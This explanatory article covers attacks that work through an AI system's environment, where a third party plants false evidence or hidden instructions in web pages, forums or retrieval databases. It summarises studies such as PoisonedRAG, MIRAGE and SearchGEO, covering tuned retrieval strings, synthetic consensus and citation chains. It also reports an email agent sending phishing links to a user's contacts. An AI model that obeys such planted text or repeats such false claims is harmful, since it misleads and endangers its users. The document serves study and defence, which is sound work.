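# Attacks on AI systems through their environment when the user and the model are both honest

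## Who is honest, who is not, and where the attack takes place

Many AI systems depend on material that neither the developer nor the person using the system produced. A chatbot with web access depends on web pages, a shopping assistant on listings and reviews, and a recommender (software that chooses which videos, posts or products to show someone) on other people's clicks. This material is the system's environment. In an environment-only attack, the adversary changes the environment in order to change what the system tells a user or does on the user's behalf, but never takes part in the exchange between the system and the person who is harmed. The user asks an honest question, the model has no hidden aim, and only the adversary has bad intent.

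Alex Rivlin, who runs a real estate company in Las Vegas, fell victim to such an attack in 2025. According to The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025), he wanted to book a shuttle to a cruise ship and searched Google for Royal Caribbean's customer service number. An AI Overview, the machine-written answer Google shows for some searches, gave him a number. The person who answered knew the price and pickup points of the company's shuttles in Venice, had explanations ready for the odd fees, and took his card details for a $768 payment. Two bogus charges appeared the next day. Rivlin cancelled the card and got the charges reversed.

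Scammers usually do this by posting on review sites and message boards that a number they control is a company's help line. If enough pages repeat the number, a search system may present it as fact. The newspaper's columnist and Mike Blumenthal, a search analyst, found that both Google and ChatGPT gave out the number that had fooled Rivlin as the help line of other cruise companies, including Disney. A Google spokesman said the company had acted on several of these examples and was working on "rarer queries like these". Fake numbers were still appearing in AI Overviews the following spring, according to Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026).

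### How planted material becomes an answer

A search agent, such as ChatGPT with web search, is a language model that searches the web, reads the results and writes an answer or takes an action. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents when a question is asked and adds them to the model's input so that the model can answer from them. Developers adopted this technique partly because models that answer from memory alone tend to make things up. A model that defers to outside sources invents less, but the same reliance makes it easier to mislead through those sources. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this the grounding paradox.

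An attacker must achieve both placement, which means getting planted material into what the system reads, and adoption, which means getting the system to treat that material as true or as a reason to act. A forged page fails at placement if no search returns it, and at adoption if the model reads it but discounts it.

The material is either false evidence or planted instructions. False evidence misinforms the model without telling it what to do, like the posts that fooled Rivlin by putting a company name next to a phone number. Security researchers call planted instructions indirect prompt injection. These instructions can work because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the fetched pages as one run of text. The developer may label some parts as trusted and others as untrusted, but those labels are part of the same text.

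Zhan and colleagues give the situation a compact notation. Treat the system as a function A that takes a query q and an environment e and returns an answer A(q, e). The adversary replaces e with an altered environment e′, and the attack has an effect when

A(q, e′) ≠ A(q, e).

The adversary does not change the user's query, q. It also cannot change the AI system, A, because it has no access to the model's weights, its internal state or the developer's instructions. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user changes q by wording a request to get around the model's safety training.

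The inequality alone is too broad, because it also holds when Royal Caribbean changes the answer by updating its own website, which is not an attack. An attack requires an adversary with a goal, written as a set G of answers that the adversary wants, and it succeeds when A(q, e′) lies in G. The adversary can also change A itself if the system learns from its environment. When a developer trains a model on web text, A depends on that earlier environment, and someone who tampered with it has changed A without going near the developer's computers. This attack belongs to the same class because the adversary still acts only through the environment, even though the effect lasts longer than one question.

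### Threat models, red teaming and success rates

Security researchers begin with a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they can access and what counts as a successful attack. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) defines one that closely matches Rivlin's situation. The user's request is benign, and the model "need not be malicious". The attacker can write or influence retrieved content and the output of the agent's tools, but cannot edit the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or the model's weights.

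Red teaming means testing a system by playing its adversary, to find failures before real adversaries do. What a red team finds depends on which adversary it plays. Some teams talk to the system directly. In *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Sap and colleagues, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with live agents that had email accounts, file systems and persistent memory, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as hostile ones. A team playing the man behind the fake help line would write web pages instead of talking to the system.

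Such tests usually measure the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the system does what the attacker wanted. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), Korgul, Yang and colleagues diverted web agents from their tasks in 25% of cases on average, and in 13% to 43% depending on the model.

Failure rates under attack can overstate the attack's effect, because systems also go wrong without an attacker. Alpay and Alpay therefore run each test twice, once with the hostile material and once with a harmless counterpart, and subtract the second failure rate from the first. The correction can be large. In fact-checking tests by Zhan and colleagues, the older model DeepSeek-V3 gave wrong verdicts on 14.7% of claims with nothing planted and on 66.2% when half of the retrieved passages were false, so the planted passages account for roughly 51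 of those 66 points.

A low attack success rate can mislead too. Zhan and colleagues also built networks of fake academic papers whose citations lead an agent in circles. Llama-3-70B had a low rate overall because only eight of its runs followed the citations far enough to count as a test. Seven of those eight ended up in the trap.

The probability that an attack works is the probability that the attacker's text reaches the agent times the probability that the agent adopts it once it does. Zhan and colleagues put the false passages directly into the responses of the agent's tools, so the passages were certain to reach it, and their percentages measure only how often the agent adopted them. An attacker on the open web would first have to get the pages in front of the agent.

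### Where the bad intent lies

Harms involving AI can be sorted by who, if anyone, intends them. Harm the user intends is usually called misuse, harm the model intends is called misalignment, and harm nobody intends is called an accident. Environment-only attacks are a fourth group, in which the user and the model are both honest but someone else is not.

Google DeepMind's researchers used a similar principle in 2025. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, divide risks into four areas, partly according to which actor has bad intent:

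- **Misuse:** the user intentionally has the system cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that it will, and the user did not ask for it.
- **Structural risks:** harm grows out of the interplay of many people, organisations and AI systems, and no single one of them is at fault.

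Of the four categories of risk, only mistakes fits Rivlin's case. It was not misuse, because Rivlin asked for nothing harmful. It was not a structural risk, because those are harms that no human or AI intends, and somebody plainly intended this one. Nor was it misalignment, because on an ordinary reading the model did not know that the number was false. Shah and colleagues say that misaligned outputs have intrinsic reasons, which lie in the model or its training, as opposed to extrinsic reasons, which lie in the surroundings. Their example of an extrinsic reason is a joke about death that falls flat because the user, unknown to the model, is at a funeral. The forged help line also looks like an extrinsic reason.

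Shah and colleagues assume there is no adversary when they discuss mistakes. They expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to reduce the risk drastically, and they recommend more capable models, gradual deployment, automatic checks on actions before the system carries them out, and keeping AI away from decisions with extreme stakes. Some of these measures, particularly the automatic checks, would help against a fraudster. But ordinary testing estimates how often things go wrong by chance, and an adversary causes failures deliberately. A failure that testers would see once in a million random queries may be the one that someone has arranged for every query about one company's help line. Shah and colleagues also argue that defences built to withstand adversaries should be enough to stop mistakes. That is reasonable where the defences monitor the right channel, but a filter on users'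 requests would not have flagged Rivlin's.

This case would count as "malicious use" as Brundage and colleagues defined it in 2018, which includes anyone who "compromises an AI system" to undermine somebody else's security. Shah and colleagues compare their notion of misuse to that definition, but theirs excludes the third party because it requires the bad actor to be the user. They do say that their four areas overlap and are not exhaustive, and they are concerned with harm on the scale of humanity, which is far greater than a fraudulent card payment.

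The boundary with misalignment is less firm than it looks, because the definition uses "know" very broadly. A model counts as knowing the factor behind the harm if researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to predict that factor. Suppose a probe could predict from a model's activations that a page was probably fraudulent, and the model passed on the number anyway. The model would then count as knowing about the fraud, and the case would be at least partly one of misalignment.

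### Borderline cases

Shah and colleagues mention an AI system that failed to recognise sarcasm and suggested adding glue to make cheese stick to pizza. The mechanism is close to what happened to Rivlin, since a system found text on the web and accepted it. But this was an accident, because the joke's author was not trying to deceive an AI system. Such accidents are useful to testers, because a system that accepts a joke would probably accept a lie in the same place, but they are a poor guide to how often attackers will try.

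A dishonest seller who only writes a false listing and waits for shopping agents to read it is making an environment-only attack, but one who haggles with the buyer's agent has joined the exchange. The haggling seller can see how the agent replies, drop a lie that is not working and try another, whereas a seller who writes a listing has to fix e′ before the question arrives. Haggling also gives the agent one advantage, because it can tell that it is dealing with someone who wants its user's money.

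Fake accounts on a recommender are formally users of the same system as their victims, but they still count as third parties because the classification depends on the exchange between the system and the person harmed. For that person, other accounts' clicks are part of the environment, whether they come from real customers or scripts.

By the same rule, a user is honest if they want what the request says and intend no harm by it. A model is honest, for this purpose, if it is not knowingly working against the user or the developer. Neither has to be careful or correct. Rivlin noticed an unfamiliar company name on the card charge and went ahead, and DeepSeek-V3 misjudged about one claim in seven when nobody was trying to fool it. Whether the user and model are honest also doesn't determine who is to blame. Rivlin mostly blamed the crooks and himself, while the Post's columnist largely blamed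 Google. Two search specialists pointed out that Google has databases of vetted business information it could have used.

### The AI Agent Traps taxonomy

A different group at Google DeepMind addressed hostile environments directly in 2026. In *AI Agent Traps*, Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues define a trap as content designed to misdirect or exploit an AI agent that comes across it in a web page or other digital resource. They compare the problem to a self-driving car having to recognise a road sign that someone has tampered with. They divide traps into six types, according to the part of the agent's working cycle that each type targets.

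| Type of trap | Target | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Hides commands where software reads and people do not look | Orders in a page's metadata |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Slants the wording or framing of sources | Text that presents a product as the industry standard |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | Corrupts knowledge bases, stored memories or worked examples | Invented records in a company wiki |
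| Behavioural control | Action | Commands the agent to use its powers against its user | An email that gets an assistant to send out private data |
| Systemic | Many agents at once | Exploits the tendency of similar agents to react alike | A fabricated financial report that sets off a wave of selling |
| Human-in-the-loop | The person supervising | Uses the agent's output to mislead its overseer | A technical summary that a non-expert waves through |

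Content injection and behavioural control rely mostly on planted instructions. False evidence appears mainly in semantic manipulation and in the poisoning of knowledge bases, which Franklin and colleagues classify under cognitive state. Rivlin's fake help line most resembles knowledge-base poisoning, with the open web serving as the knowledge base.

The evidence is uneven across the six types of trap. For content injection, Franklin and colleagues cite a test on 280 web pages in which instructions hidden in the page code changed models' summaries in 15% to 29% of cases, depending on the model. They describe systemic and human-in-the-loop traps as more theoretical. Franklin made a stronger claim in an X post quoted by The Decoder, writing that every type has "documented proof-of-concept attacks". Both statements can be true, since a proof of concept may be a small laboratory demonstration,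 but the paper's wording is the better guide to the two newer types. One of its main illustrations of a systemic trap, the 2010 stock market "Flash Crash", began with a large automated sell order and involved no planted information.

The taxonomy by Franklin and colleagues also includes attacks by dishonest users. In one of its attacks on memory, the attacker poses as an ordinary user and asks the agent to repeat what other people have told it. The older term "misuse" covers this case, because the user is the adversary. Since the taxonomy sorts attacks by target rather than by who is honest, anyone using a success rate from it needs to check whether the attacker was the user.

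### Two precedents without chatbots

On 23 April 2013, hackers broke into the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The Dow Jones index fell from 14,697 to 14,554 and quickly recovered (MPR News, *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account*, 2013). The companies in the S&P 500 lost more than $136 billion in value within seconds (Gambini, *With one false tweet, Hack Crash led to real panic*, 2015).

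Joe Saluzzi of Themis Trading told NPR's Zarroli that high-speed trading programs were almost certainly the reason the fall was so fast, since computers can now read news. Their exact role remains an inference because trading firms keep their algorithms secret. Tero Karppi, a media scholar who studied the episode with Kate Crawford, told Gambini that the algorithms had worked as designed. If so, the episode has the form of an environment-only attack, because the hackers broke into a news source but did not tamper with the trading programs or the instructions of the people who ran them. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* notes that the report never appeared on the agency's own news wire, so checking the tweet against the wire at the time would have revealed a reason to wait.

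The second precedent was a work of art, Simon Weckert's *Google Maps Hacks* (2020), which describes a handcart with 99 second-hand smartphones that could turn a green street red on Google Maps and so send drivers another way. Google Maps estimates traffic from the speed and position of its users' phones, so a dense, slow cluster of phones looks like a jam. Weckert told Android Authority, in *One year, 99 phones* (2020), that each phone had its own Google account and SIM card, so they were formally 99 users of the service. Others repeated the trick, in one case with only 20 phones. There is no count of drivers who changed course.

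Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020) lists the trick's limits. The cart had to keep moving, and the street had to be otherwise empty. A single car driving past at normal speed made Google Maps show the traffic as normal again. The phones could mislead Google Maps only where it had almost no honest data. The corresponding condition on the web is a data void, a query on which so little reliable material exists that a few planted pages can dominate. A request for a cruise line's shuttle desk may well be one, which would fit the Google spokesman's remark about rarer queries.

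## How planted material reaches the AI

The forged help line that fooled Rivlin had to get through five steps before Google's AI Overview could repeat it.

1. Someone publishes the text, and it stays online. Many forums accept posts from a new account within minutes, while a newspaper or a health authority publishes nothing from strangers.
2. A search engine indexes the page, which means that its crawler copies the page into the collection the engine searches. This can take hours on a busy site and weeks on an unknown one.
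3. The engine ranks the page near the top for a query that the agent issues. This is usually the hardest step, because the page has to beat everything else on the subject and the attacker does not see the agent's queries.
4. The agent opens the page. Some agents skip this and read only the snippet, the sentence or two that the engine shows with each result.
5. The planted passage stays in the model's input after the software has cut the retrieved text to length.

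A planted page must pass every step to reach the model, so the chances multiply. A page with an 80% chance at each of five steps would reach the model about a third of the time. Many laboratory studies, such as the fact-checking tests by Zhan and colleagues, skip most of these steps.

### From search poisoning to GEO

People have tried to influence how search engines rank pages for as long as search engines have existed. Search engine optimization (SEO) means making a page rank higher, and most of it is legitimate, such as writing clear titles and using the words people search for. Search poisoning uses the same techniques to promote pages used for fraud or malware. Google's original ranking method counted a link to a page as a vote for it, so spammers built link farms, groups of sites that exist only to link to one another and to the page they are promoting. Others break into a respectable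 website, such as a school's, and add their own pages, which benefit from the site's reputation.

Both methods take ongoing work because search engines have rules against them. Targeting a query with no competition takes less work. These gaps, called data voids, form around rare questions, newly coined terms, and breaking news that reporters have not yet written about. An ordinary page may rank first for such a query because it is the only one on the subject.

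Generative engine optimization (GEO) tries to get material into the answer a model writes, whereas search engine optimization (SEO) tries to get a page into a prominent position in a list that a person reads. The name comes from *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (Aggarwal et al., 2024). According to *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), that paper treated the task as an optimization problem and showed that authoritative language, citations, quotations and statistics can affect whether a source appears in the answer. Nestaas and colleagues later showed that web content can bias a model towards products an attacker has chosen. But Zhang and colleagues point out that GEO research largely starts from a fixed set of top search results. It therefore doesn't address how to get a page into those results, which is hard enough to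 support a conventional SEO industry worth more than $80 billion a year.

GEO has also become a business. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) found 13 providers that openly offered to make clients more visible in AI answers. The English-language providers that disclosed a price charged $29 to $2,500 a month. The researchers then bought one vendor's cheapest option, for $14, to promote an imaging technique they had invented. Within 28 minutes, the vendor had put 13 posts on five Chinese sites. An hour later, ByteDance's chatbot Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated details that had existed nowhere before the purchase. This was a single purchase on a subject with no competition, so it shows that the service can work but not how often.

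People often plant such posts on Reddit. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes companies that advertise brand placements there as a way to change AI search results. The volunteer moderators of the r/biohackers forum banned discussion of peptides because they could not keep up with sellers' fake posts.

### Ranking by similarity

Web search engines combine many signals. A company's internal knowledge base, or a chatbot that answers from uploaded files, often ranks by embedding alone. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The system computes a vector for every document in advance and one for each question as it arrives. It then fetches the K documents closest to the question, where K is often five. The usual measure of closeness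 is cosine similarity:

sim(q, d) = E(q) · E(d) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(d)‖)

Here E(q) and E(d) are the vectors of the question and the document, and the value is 1 when they point the same way. The value doesn't depend on whether the document is true or who wrote it.

According to *PoisonedRAG* (2024), an attack on a retrieval-augmented system succeeds only if the retriever returns the planted passage for the target question and the model then gives the attacker's answer. The simplest way to get the passage retrieved is to begin it with the question itself. With five planted texts per question in a database of 2,681,468 clean ones, the attack succeeded on 97% of questions.

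The size of the database hardly matters because only the few documents closest to the question reach the model. If the model receives five documents, five planted texts can fill every place and leave no clean text to contradict them. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, a USENIX Security 2026 paper by Chang, Bao and colleagues, reports that the same method succeeded 58% of the time with a single planted text and the model LLaMA-2-7B. That figure and the earlier one both assume that the attacker knows the exact question.

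Chang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a retriever would return planted instructions when users ask ordinary questions. Earlier tests had mostly guaranteed retrieval, for example by having the user ask about the "latest email" and making that email the hostile one. The researchers took 100 questions for each of 11 standard document collections, which ranged from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each question, they added one hostile text and checked whether it was in the top five results.

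Without tuning, a planted order to ignore other sources never reached the AI. This makes sense because such an order has little in common with a question about, for example, travel expenses. Putting the user's question in front of the order helped only modestly, and on a collection of debate arguments it worked about 20% of the time.

The researchers then wrote a program that searched for a short string of words to put in front of the order. It tried many candidates, kept those that brought the text closest to the question, and varied them. Ten tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough for near-perfect retrieval on most collections. The two hardest needed about 15 tokens and typically reached more than 80%. The search cost as little as $0.21 per question and required only paid access to the embedding model, not access to the other documents.

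Untuned planted instructions may be much less dangerous than tests that skip retrieval suggest, but a modest amount of tuning removes most of the protection that retrieval provides in systems that rank by embedding. The tuning is specific to the embedding model, however, and a string that the researchers built for a small Qwen model got into the top five results only 10% of the time when the system used OpenAI's. They did not test systems that combine embeddings with keyword search or re-rank the results with another model, so the finding applies better to mailboxes and company files than to the open web.

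Their tests on email assistants also show that planted material can rank highly without the agent adopting it. With a tuned string, the hostile email ranked in the top five in every test of a single agent running on GPT-4o. The agent gave the attacker's chosen answer in only 2% of runs, but in 92% it followed an order to send a phishing link to all of the user's contacts.

### Poisoning without knowing the question

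Real attackers rarely know how a user will phrase a question. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that works without this knowledge. The attack starts from a genuine document, such as a medical article, and produces a version in which one or more facts are false.

A language model first lists the document's factual claims. It then writes questions that six kinds of reader, from novice to expert, might ask. The six kinds come from Ellis's model of information seeking. Next, the language model rewrites the article around the false claim and works some of the questions into the prose. Finally, the attacker scores drafts on a stand-in retriever and language model, and revises them until the scores stop improving. The attacker never queries the target system.

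The researchers tested the attack on real questions that they had not used to construct it. An attack succeeds only if the retriever returns the false document and the model gives the false answer to the same question. On biomedical literature, the retriever put the false document in the top five for 75.7% of questions, and the model gave the false answer in 78.3% of those cases, for an overall success rate of about 59%. The two rates were 99.7% and 95.8% on financial reports, and 100% and 74.8% on articles about recent events. *PoisonedRAG*'s method, when given the imagined questions instead of the real ones, succeeded about 39% of the time on the biomedical set.

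Falsifying many facts with one document was much harder. On the biomedical set, retrieval fell to 40.2% and adoption to 46.8%, for an overall success rate of about 19%.

Reading more sources may not make a system safer. When Chen and colleagues raised the number of retrieved documents from five to 20, the attack's overall success rate stayed at about 59% to 60%. The false document reached the model more often, in 95.1% of cases instead of 75.7%, but the model became less likely to adopt the false claim after retrieving it, with the rate falling from 78.3% to 62.8%.

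These tests begin with the false document already in the database, so they leave out publication and indexing. The main tests used GPT-4o mini, a small, older model. The adoption rates may not hold for current models, but the retrieval rates don't depend on which model writes the answer.

### Editing pages that agents already read

An attacker can also avoid the ranking problem by adding text to a page that already ranks well. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech studied this on deep-research agents, which split a question into many searches and write a long report with citations. The attacker in their study can only do what anyone can do, which is comment on a Reddit thread, edit a Wikipedia article or post on a community forum, and has no control over the search engine or the agent.

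The attack relies on agents returning to the same pages. The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the pages retrieved came from sites where users post the content, and some of these pages came up repeatedly. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products. An attacker who finds such a page doesn't need to guess how users will word their questions.

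The researchers placed software between the agent and its search service instead of posting anything on the live web. Whenever the results included a chosen page, the software added a short recommendation of something that does not exist, such as an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin. If the search engine did not return the page, the software left the results unchanged.

In the main test, the researchers added about 13 words to the search snippet. The snippet is normally all these agents see of a Reddit thread, because Reddit blocks the simple page requests they make. In a separate test, the researchers gave the agents whole threads with about 130 planted words at the end.

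| What the researchers altered | Altered text reached the agent | Report named the fake entity, when the text reached the agent | Report named the fake entity, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One page's snippet | 57–76% | 38–51% | 22–37% |
| Three pages' snippets | 66–88% | 42–62% | 33–46% |
| Snippets from a whole subreddit or forum section | 67–90% | 23–61% | 20–51% |
| Three full threads | 36–76% | 30–53% | 18–31% |

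Each range covers the three agents. The paper's abstract gives 38–51% of reports, but this counts only runs in which the search engine returned the altered page. Over all runs, the figure for one page was 22–37%, which is still high for 13 words.

The differences between agents come partly from the last step, where software decides what to keep. Co-STORM passed every retrieved snippet into its store of findings. OmniThink kept only the three pieces of text most similar to each section of its report, and it named the fake entity least often. When the agents read whole threads, the planted words made up at most 4% of the retrieved text, but none removed suspicious passages from the pages they fetched.

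Some of the study's choices make the attack easier. The researchers picked their target pages by watching the agents' own searches, and chose topics on which people often consult forums. They also put the planted words directly into the snippet, whereas someone commenting on a real thread cannot choose which sentence the search engine shows. But in the full-thread test, they put the words at the end, where software is most likely to cut them.

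They also did not measure whether a planted comment would survive moderation. Zhang told 404 Media that a planted restaurant tip is hard to tell from a genuine one. A Reddit spokesperson replied that the company has 20 years of experience detecting manipulated content. When Liu and colleagues tried to post from new accounts on 22 sites, Reddit was one of the harder sites to post on because it required a record of well-received posts and its communities were strict about deleting content. An established account would have less trouble posting there.

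After the first version of the study appeared, moderators of a forum on medical supplements reported already seeing attacks of this kind. Zhang and colleagues then simulated such an attack using 460 supplement questions adapted from Reddit posts. The altered text reached Co-STORM in 21.5% of runs, and 10% of the reports recommended a compound that does not exist.

The researchers could not run the attack on commercial agents without putting false content on the public web, so they only counted citations. Pages written by users made up 12.1% of the sources that Gemini Deep Research cited, but only three of OpenAI Deep Research's 748 citations. Commercial agents may therefore differ widely in how exposed they are, though an agent can also read pages it does not cite.

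### Tests on the live web

In February 2026, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested whether AI systems would repeat a false claim he planted online. He spent 20 minutes writing an article on his personal website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited a South Dakota championship he had made up. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that within a day ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim, and that only Anthropic's Claude was not fooled. That result alone does not show whether Claude read the article and discounted it or never received it.

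The subject was nearly a perfect data void. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's record of search interest in it is a flat line.

Ahrefs, an SEO software company, had done something similar in December 2025 with an invented maker of luxury paperweights. It spread conflicting stories about the firm and put 56 questions to eight AI platforms. PPC Land's *What Ahrefs fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search* reports that almost all of the platforms used the false stories, even though the firm's official page denied them. The journalist Roger Montti objected that Ahrefs had missed the significance of its findings. Treating the official page as the truth is a problem here, because nobody outside the experiment had ever written about the company and a model had little basis for favoring one unknown page over another.

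Liu and colleagues ran a more systematic test in April 2026. They wrote articles about an invented concept, an invented product, and an opinion on a widely discussed topic. They published each on nine sites that AI search tools often cite, using distinctive phrases to trace the text. Then they asked ten AI search platforms questions every day.

Eight of the ten platforms cited the articles on the made-up concept within seven days. Only three cited the articles on the product, and only three cited those on the opinion. Once a platform had started citing the concept articles, it did so in 62.9% of its answers on average, and 32.2% of the answers contained one of the planted phrases. Those rates were 36.4% and 4.7% for the product, and 18.8% and 3.5% for the opinion. Platforms therefore often cited an article without repeating its distinctive claims.

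Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, summed this up by writing that other topics "mostly didn't land". That fits the comparison of three subjects but is too strong for the study as a whole. In a follow-up with ten more made-up topics, including foods, places and products, at least one platform picked up nine of them, and a typical topic reached about five platforms. This confirms that it is easy to plant material on subjects with no existing coverage, but the follow-up didn't test subjects that already have a lot of it.

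The choice of site mattered a great deal. In each of five matched comparisons on little-known places, an article on a site that AI tools often cite showed up before the matching article on a site they rarely cite. The best of the rarely cited sites needed 20 posts before any platform picked them up. Forty posts on a self-hosted WordPress site got no citation within a week. Germain succeeded with one article on his own site, perhaps because nothing else answered his question, or because his site already had some standing.

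Of the 22 publishing sites the researchers tried, 15 had low or medium barriers to both opening an account and posting. Doubao cited the made-up concept a day after publication, while ChatGPT took several days. The researchers deleted all their articles after 11 days, but Doubao was still citing the concept on day 15.

### Obscure topics and contested ones

Chang and colleagues measure how crowded a subject is by taking, for each question, the similarity score of the fifth-best clean document, which a planted text has to beat to enter the top five. On a collection of nutrition and medical texts, that score averaged about 0.64, and their tuned attack never failed. On a large collection of web passages, it averaged 0.75 where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. Having several documents that closely answered a question protected it, but the total number of documents in the collection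 made no visible difference.

A data void is a question for which that score is low. Web search engines rank pages on more than similarity, but the same logic probably explains much of what happened in the hot-dog test and with the made-up concept. On a contested subject, a planted page has to displace good pages to reach the model, and the model still receives the good pages that remain.

The made-up product fits less well, since it was as new to the web as the concept was. Questions about what to buy may have returned pages about real competing products, but Liu and colleagues changed the subject and the kind of question together, so they could not separate the two effects.

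Wide coverage of a subject also protects it much better against new pages than against edits to old ones. A subject can have thousands of good pages and still be open to attack if strangers can write on the ones that agents read. Cancelling a Comcast contract is a popular subject, but it was among the most exposed in the study by Zhang and colleagues because agents kept returning to the same forum threads. Weight-loss supplements gave the attack almost no openings, probably because health authorities and similar sites dominated the search results.

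Few people ask obscure questions, which limits how many people an attacker can reach by planting answers to them. Nobody will search for an invented concept until someone gives them a reason to. A company that wants every chatbot to call its antivirus software the best therefore has to target a common question, where its material competes with what others have written. A scammer running a fake cruise-shuttle desk needs only a few callers a week, so he can target a question nobody else has written about and wait.

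## How false evidence and planted instructions change what the AI says

Once a planted page reaches a search agent, the attack works only if the model follows the planted instruction or accepts the false evidence as true.

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared planted instructions with false evidence. The researchers hid text promoting an invented product in the code of web pages that looked harmless in a browser. One version of the text was an order to recommend the product, and the other was a made-up study in which the product did well. Google's Gemini-3-Flash recommended the product in one of 44 cases (2.3%) when the page hid the order and in eight of 44 (18.2%) when it hid the fake study. Eight of the 13 models tested never recommended the product in response to either version, so the contrast comes mostly from Gemini-3-Flash.

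### Why orders are easier to resist

Someone who asks an agent to compare diabetes supplements does not want it to take orders from the websites it reads. A developer can therefore train the model on a general rule not to accept new tasks from text in search results. The model can usually apply this rule from the text alone, because orders addressed to an AI system tend to be recognizable. The rule rarely interferes with what the user wants, although people do sometimes want an agent to follow the steps in a document.

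False evidence has no equivalent rule. A search agent that rejected every claim it read on the web would be useless, so it has to choose which claims to accept. A false claim can have the same wording as a true one. Whether a supplement lowered blood sugar in a trial depends on what happened in the trial, and training the model on the sentence can't reveal that. The model has to judge by who published the claim, who else supports it, and whether it fits what the model learned in training. An attacker can fake the publisher and the support, and the model's training doesn't cover products that didn't exist at the time.

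Chen and colleagues similarly argue from their results that safety training and the defences they tested work mainly on instructions and do little against false evidence.

### Planted pages among real search results

The test with hidden text was part of SearchGEO, a framework that measures how often a search agent recommends something because of planted pages. The researchers wrote 44 questions that a person might ask before choosing a product or service, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. They stored Google's real results for each question and replaced either the first result or the first three with planted pages. Software returned the altered list whenever the agent searched on the subject, and ordinary live results when the search was sufficiently different.

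Every planted page promoted a product that does not exist. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the pages to match the real results in depth and tone, and human reviewers removed phrases that might have revealed the pages as fake. The same model judged whether each answer recommended the invented product. A recommendation with a caveat, such as advice to see a doctor first, still counted as a successful attack.

The researchers ran 264 attacks on each of 13 models, using five modes, one of which (hidden text) had two versions. They also ran every question without planted pages, and no model recommended an invented product in any of those 572 runs.

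| Attack | What the attacker plants | Average success, 13 models | Success on Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text: order | An order in the page code | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden text: pseudo-evidence | A fake finding in the page code | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Misleading snippet | A claim in the search snippet that the page itself does not make | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Forged authority | One page that appears to come from an institution or expert | 14.2% | 27.3% |
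| Synthetic consensus | Three pages that agree and do not cite one another | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Citation chain | A forged authority, a review that cites it, and a forum post that cites both | 37.2% | 65.9% |

The last two attacks used three planted pages and the others used one, so part of their lead may come from volume.

Attacks succeeded 13.4% of the time overall, but the rate varied widely by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended an invented product, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8% of attacks. Gemini-3-Flash did so in 31.4%, and the two other Gemini models each did so in more than 20%.

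Cheaper models were often more vulnerable than more expensive models in the same family. Attacks succeeded 20.1% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 9.1% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 12.5%. Chen and colleagues warn that "pricing tiers effectively become safety tiers" if companies do not tell users about such gaps. However, around 20 attacks succeeded against Gemini-3.1-Pro but failed against each of its cheaper counterparts.

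The most resistant models seem to have resisted the planted pages in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged those pages as possibly coordinated and based its answers on the others. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.36 times per question on average, which suggests that it relied mostly on what it learned in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched 4.9 times per question and still did worse than both, so more searching was not enough by itself.

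SearchGEO assumes placement, because the agent's first search always returned the planted pages, so its percentages are adoption rates.

Its use of GPT-5.4-mini as author, judge and test subject is another weakness. Claude Opus 4.7 rejudged a sample of the answers and reached the same verdict every time. When it rewrote a sample of the planted pages, at most one result in 308 changed. But both checks used only GPT-5.4-mini's answers, so they are weaker evidence about the other 12 models.

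### Three pages by one author

Synthetic consensus means several apparently independent sources that one party wrote to agree with each other. In SearchGEO, it might consist of an institution's briefing, a forum thread and a news article, all recommending the same product. When Chen and colleagues tested Gemini-3-Flash with different numbers of these pages, the attack succeeded 39% of the time with one page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a single forged-authority page two or three times made almost no difference, and neither did moving the planted pages down the list of results.

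Agreement between sources is good evidence when the sources are independent. Suppose that someone starts out 10% sure that a product works, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a favourable review is three times as likely if the product works as if it does not, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio of 3. Each independent review then multiplies the odds by 3. After three of them the odds are

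1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3,

or 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%.

If one person wrote all three reviews, the second and third add nothing, because that person would have written them anyway. The odds are then

1/9 × 3 = 1/3,

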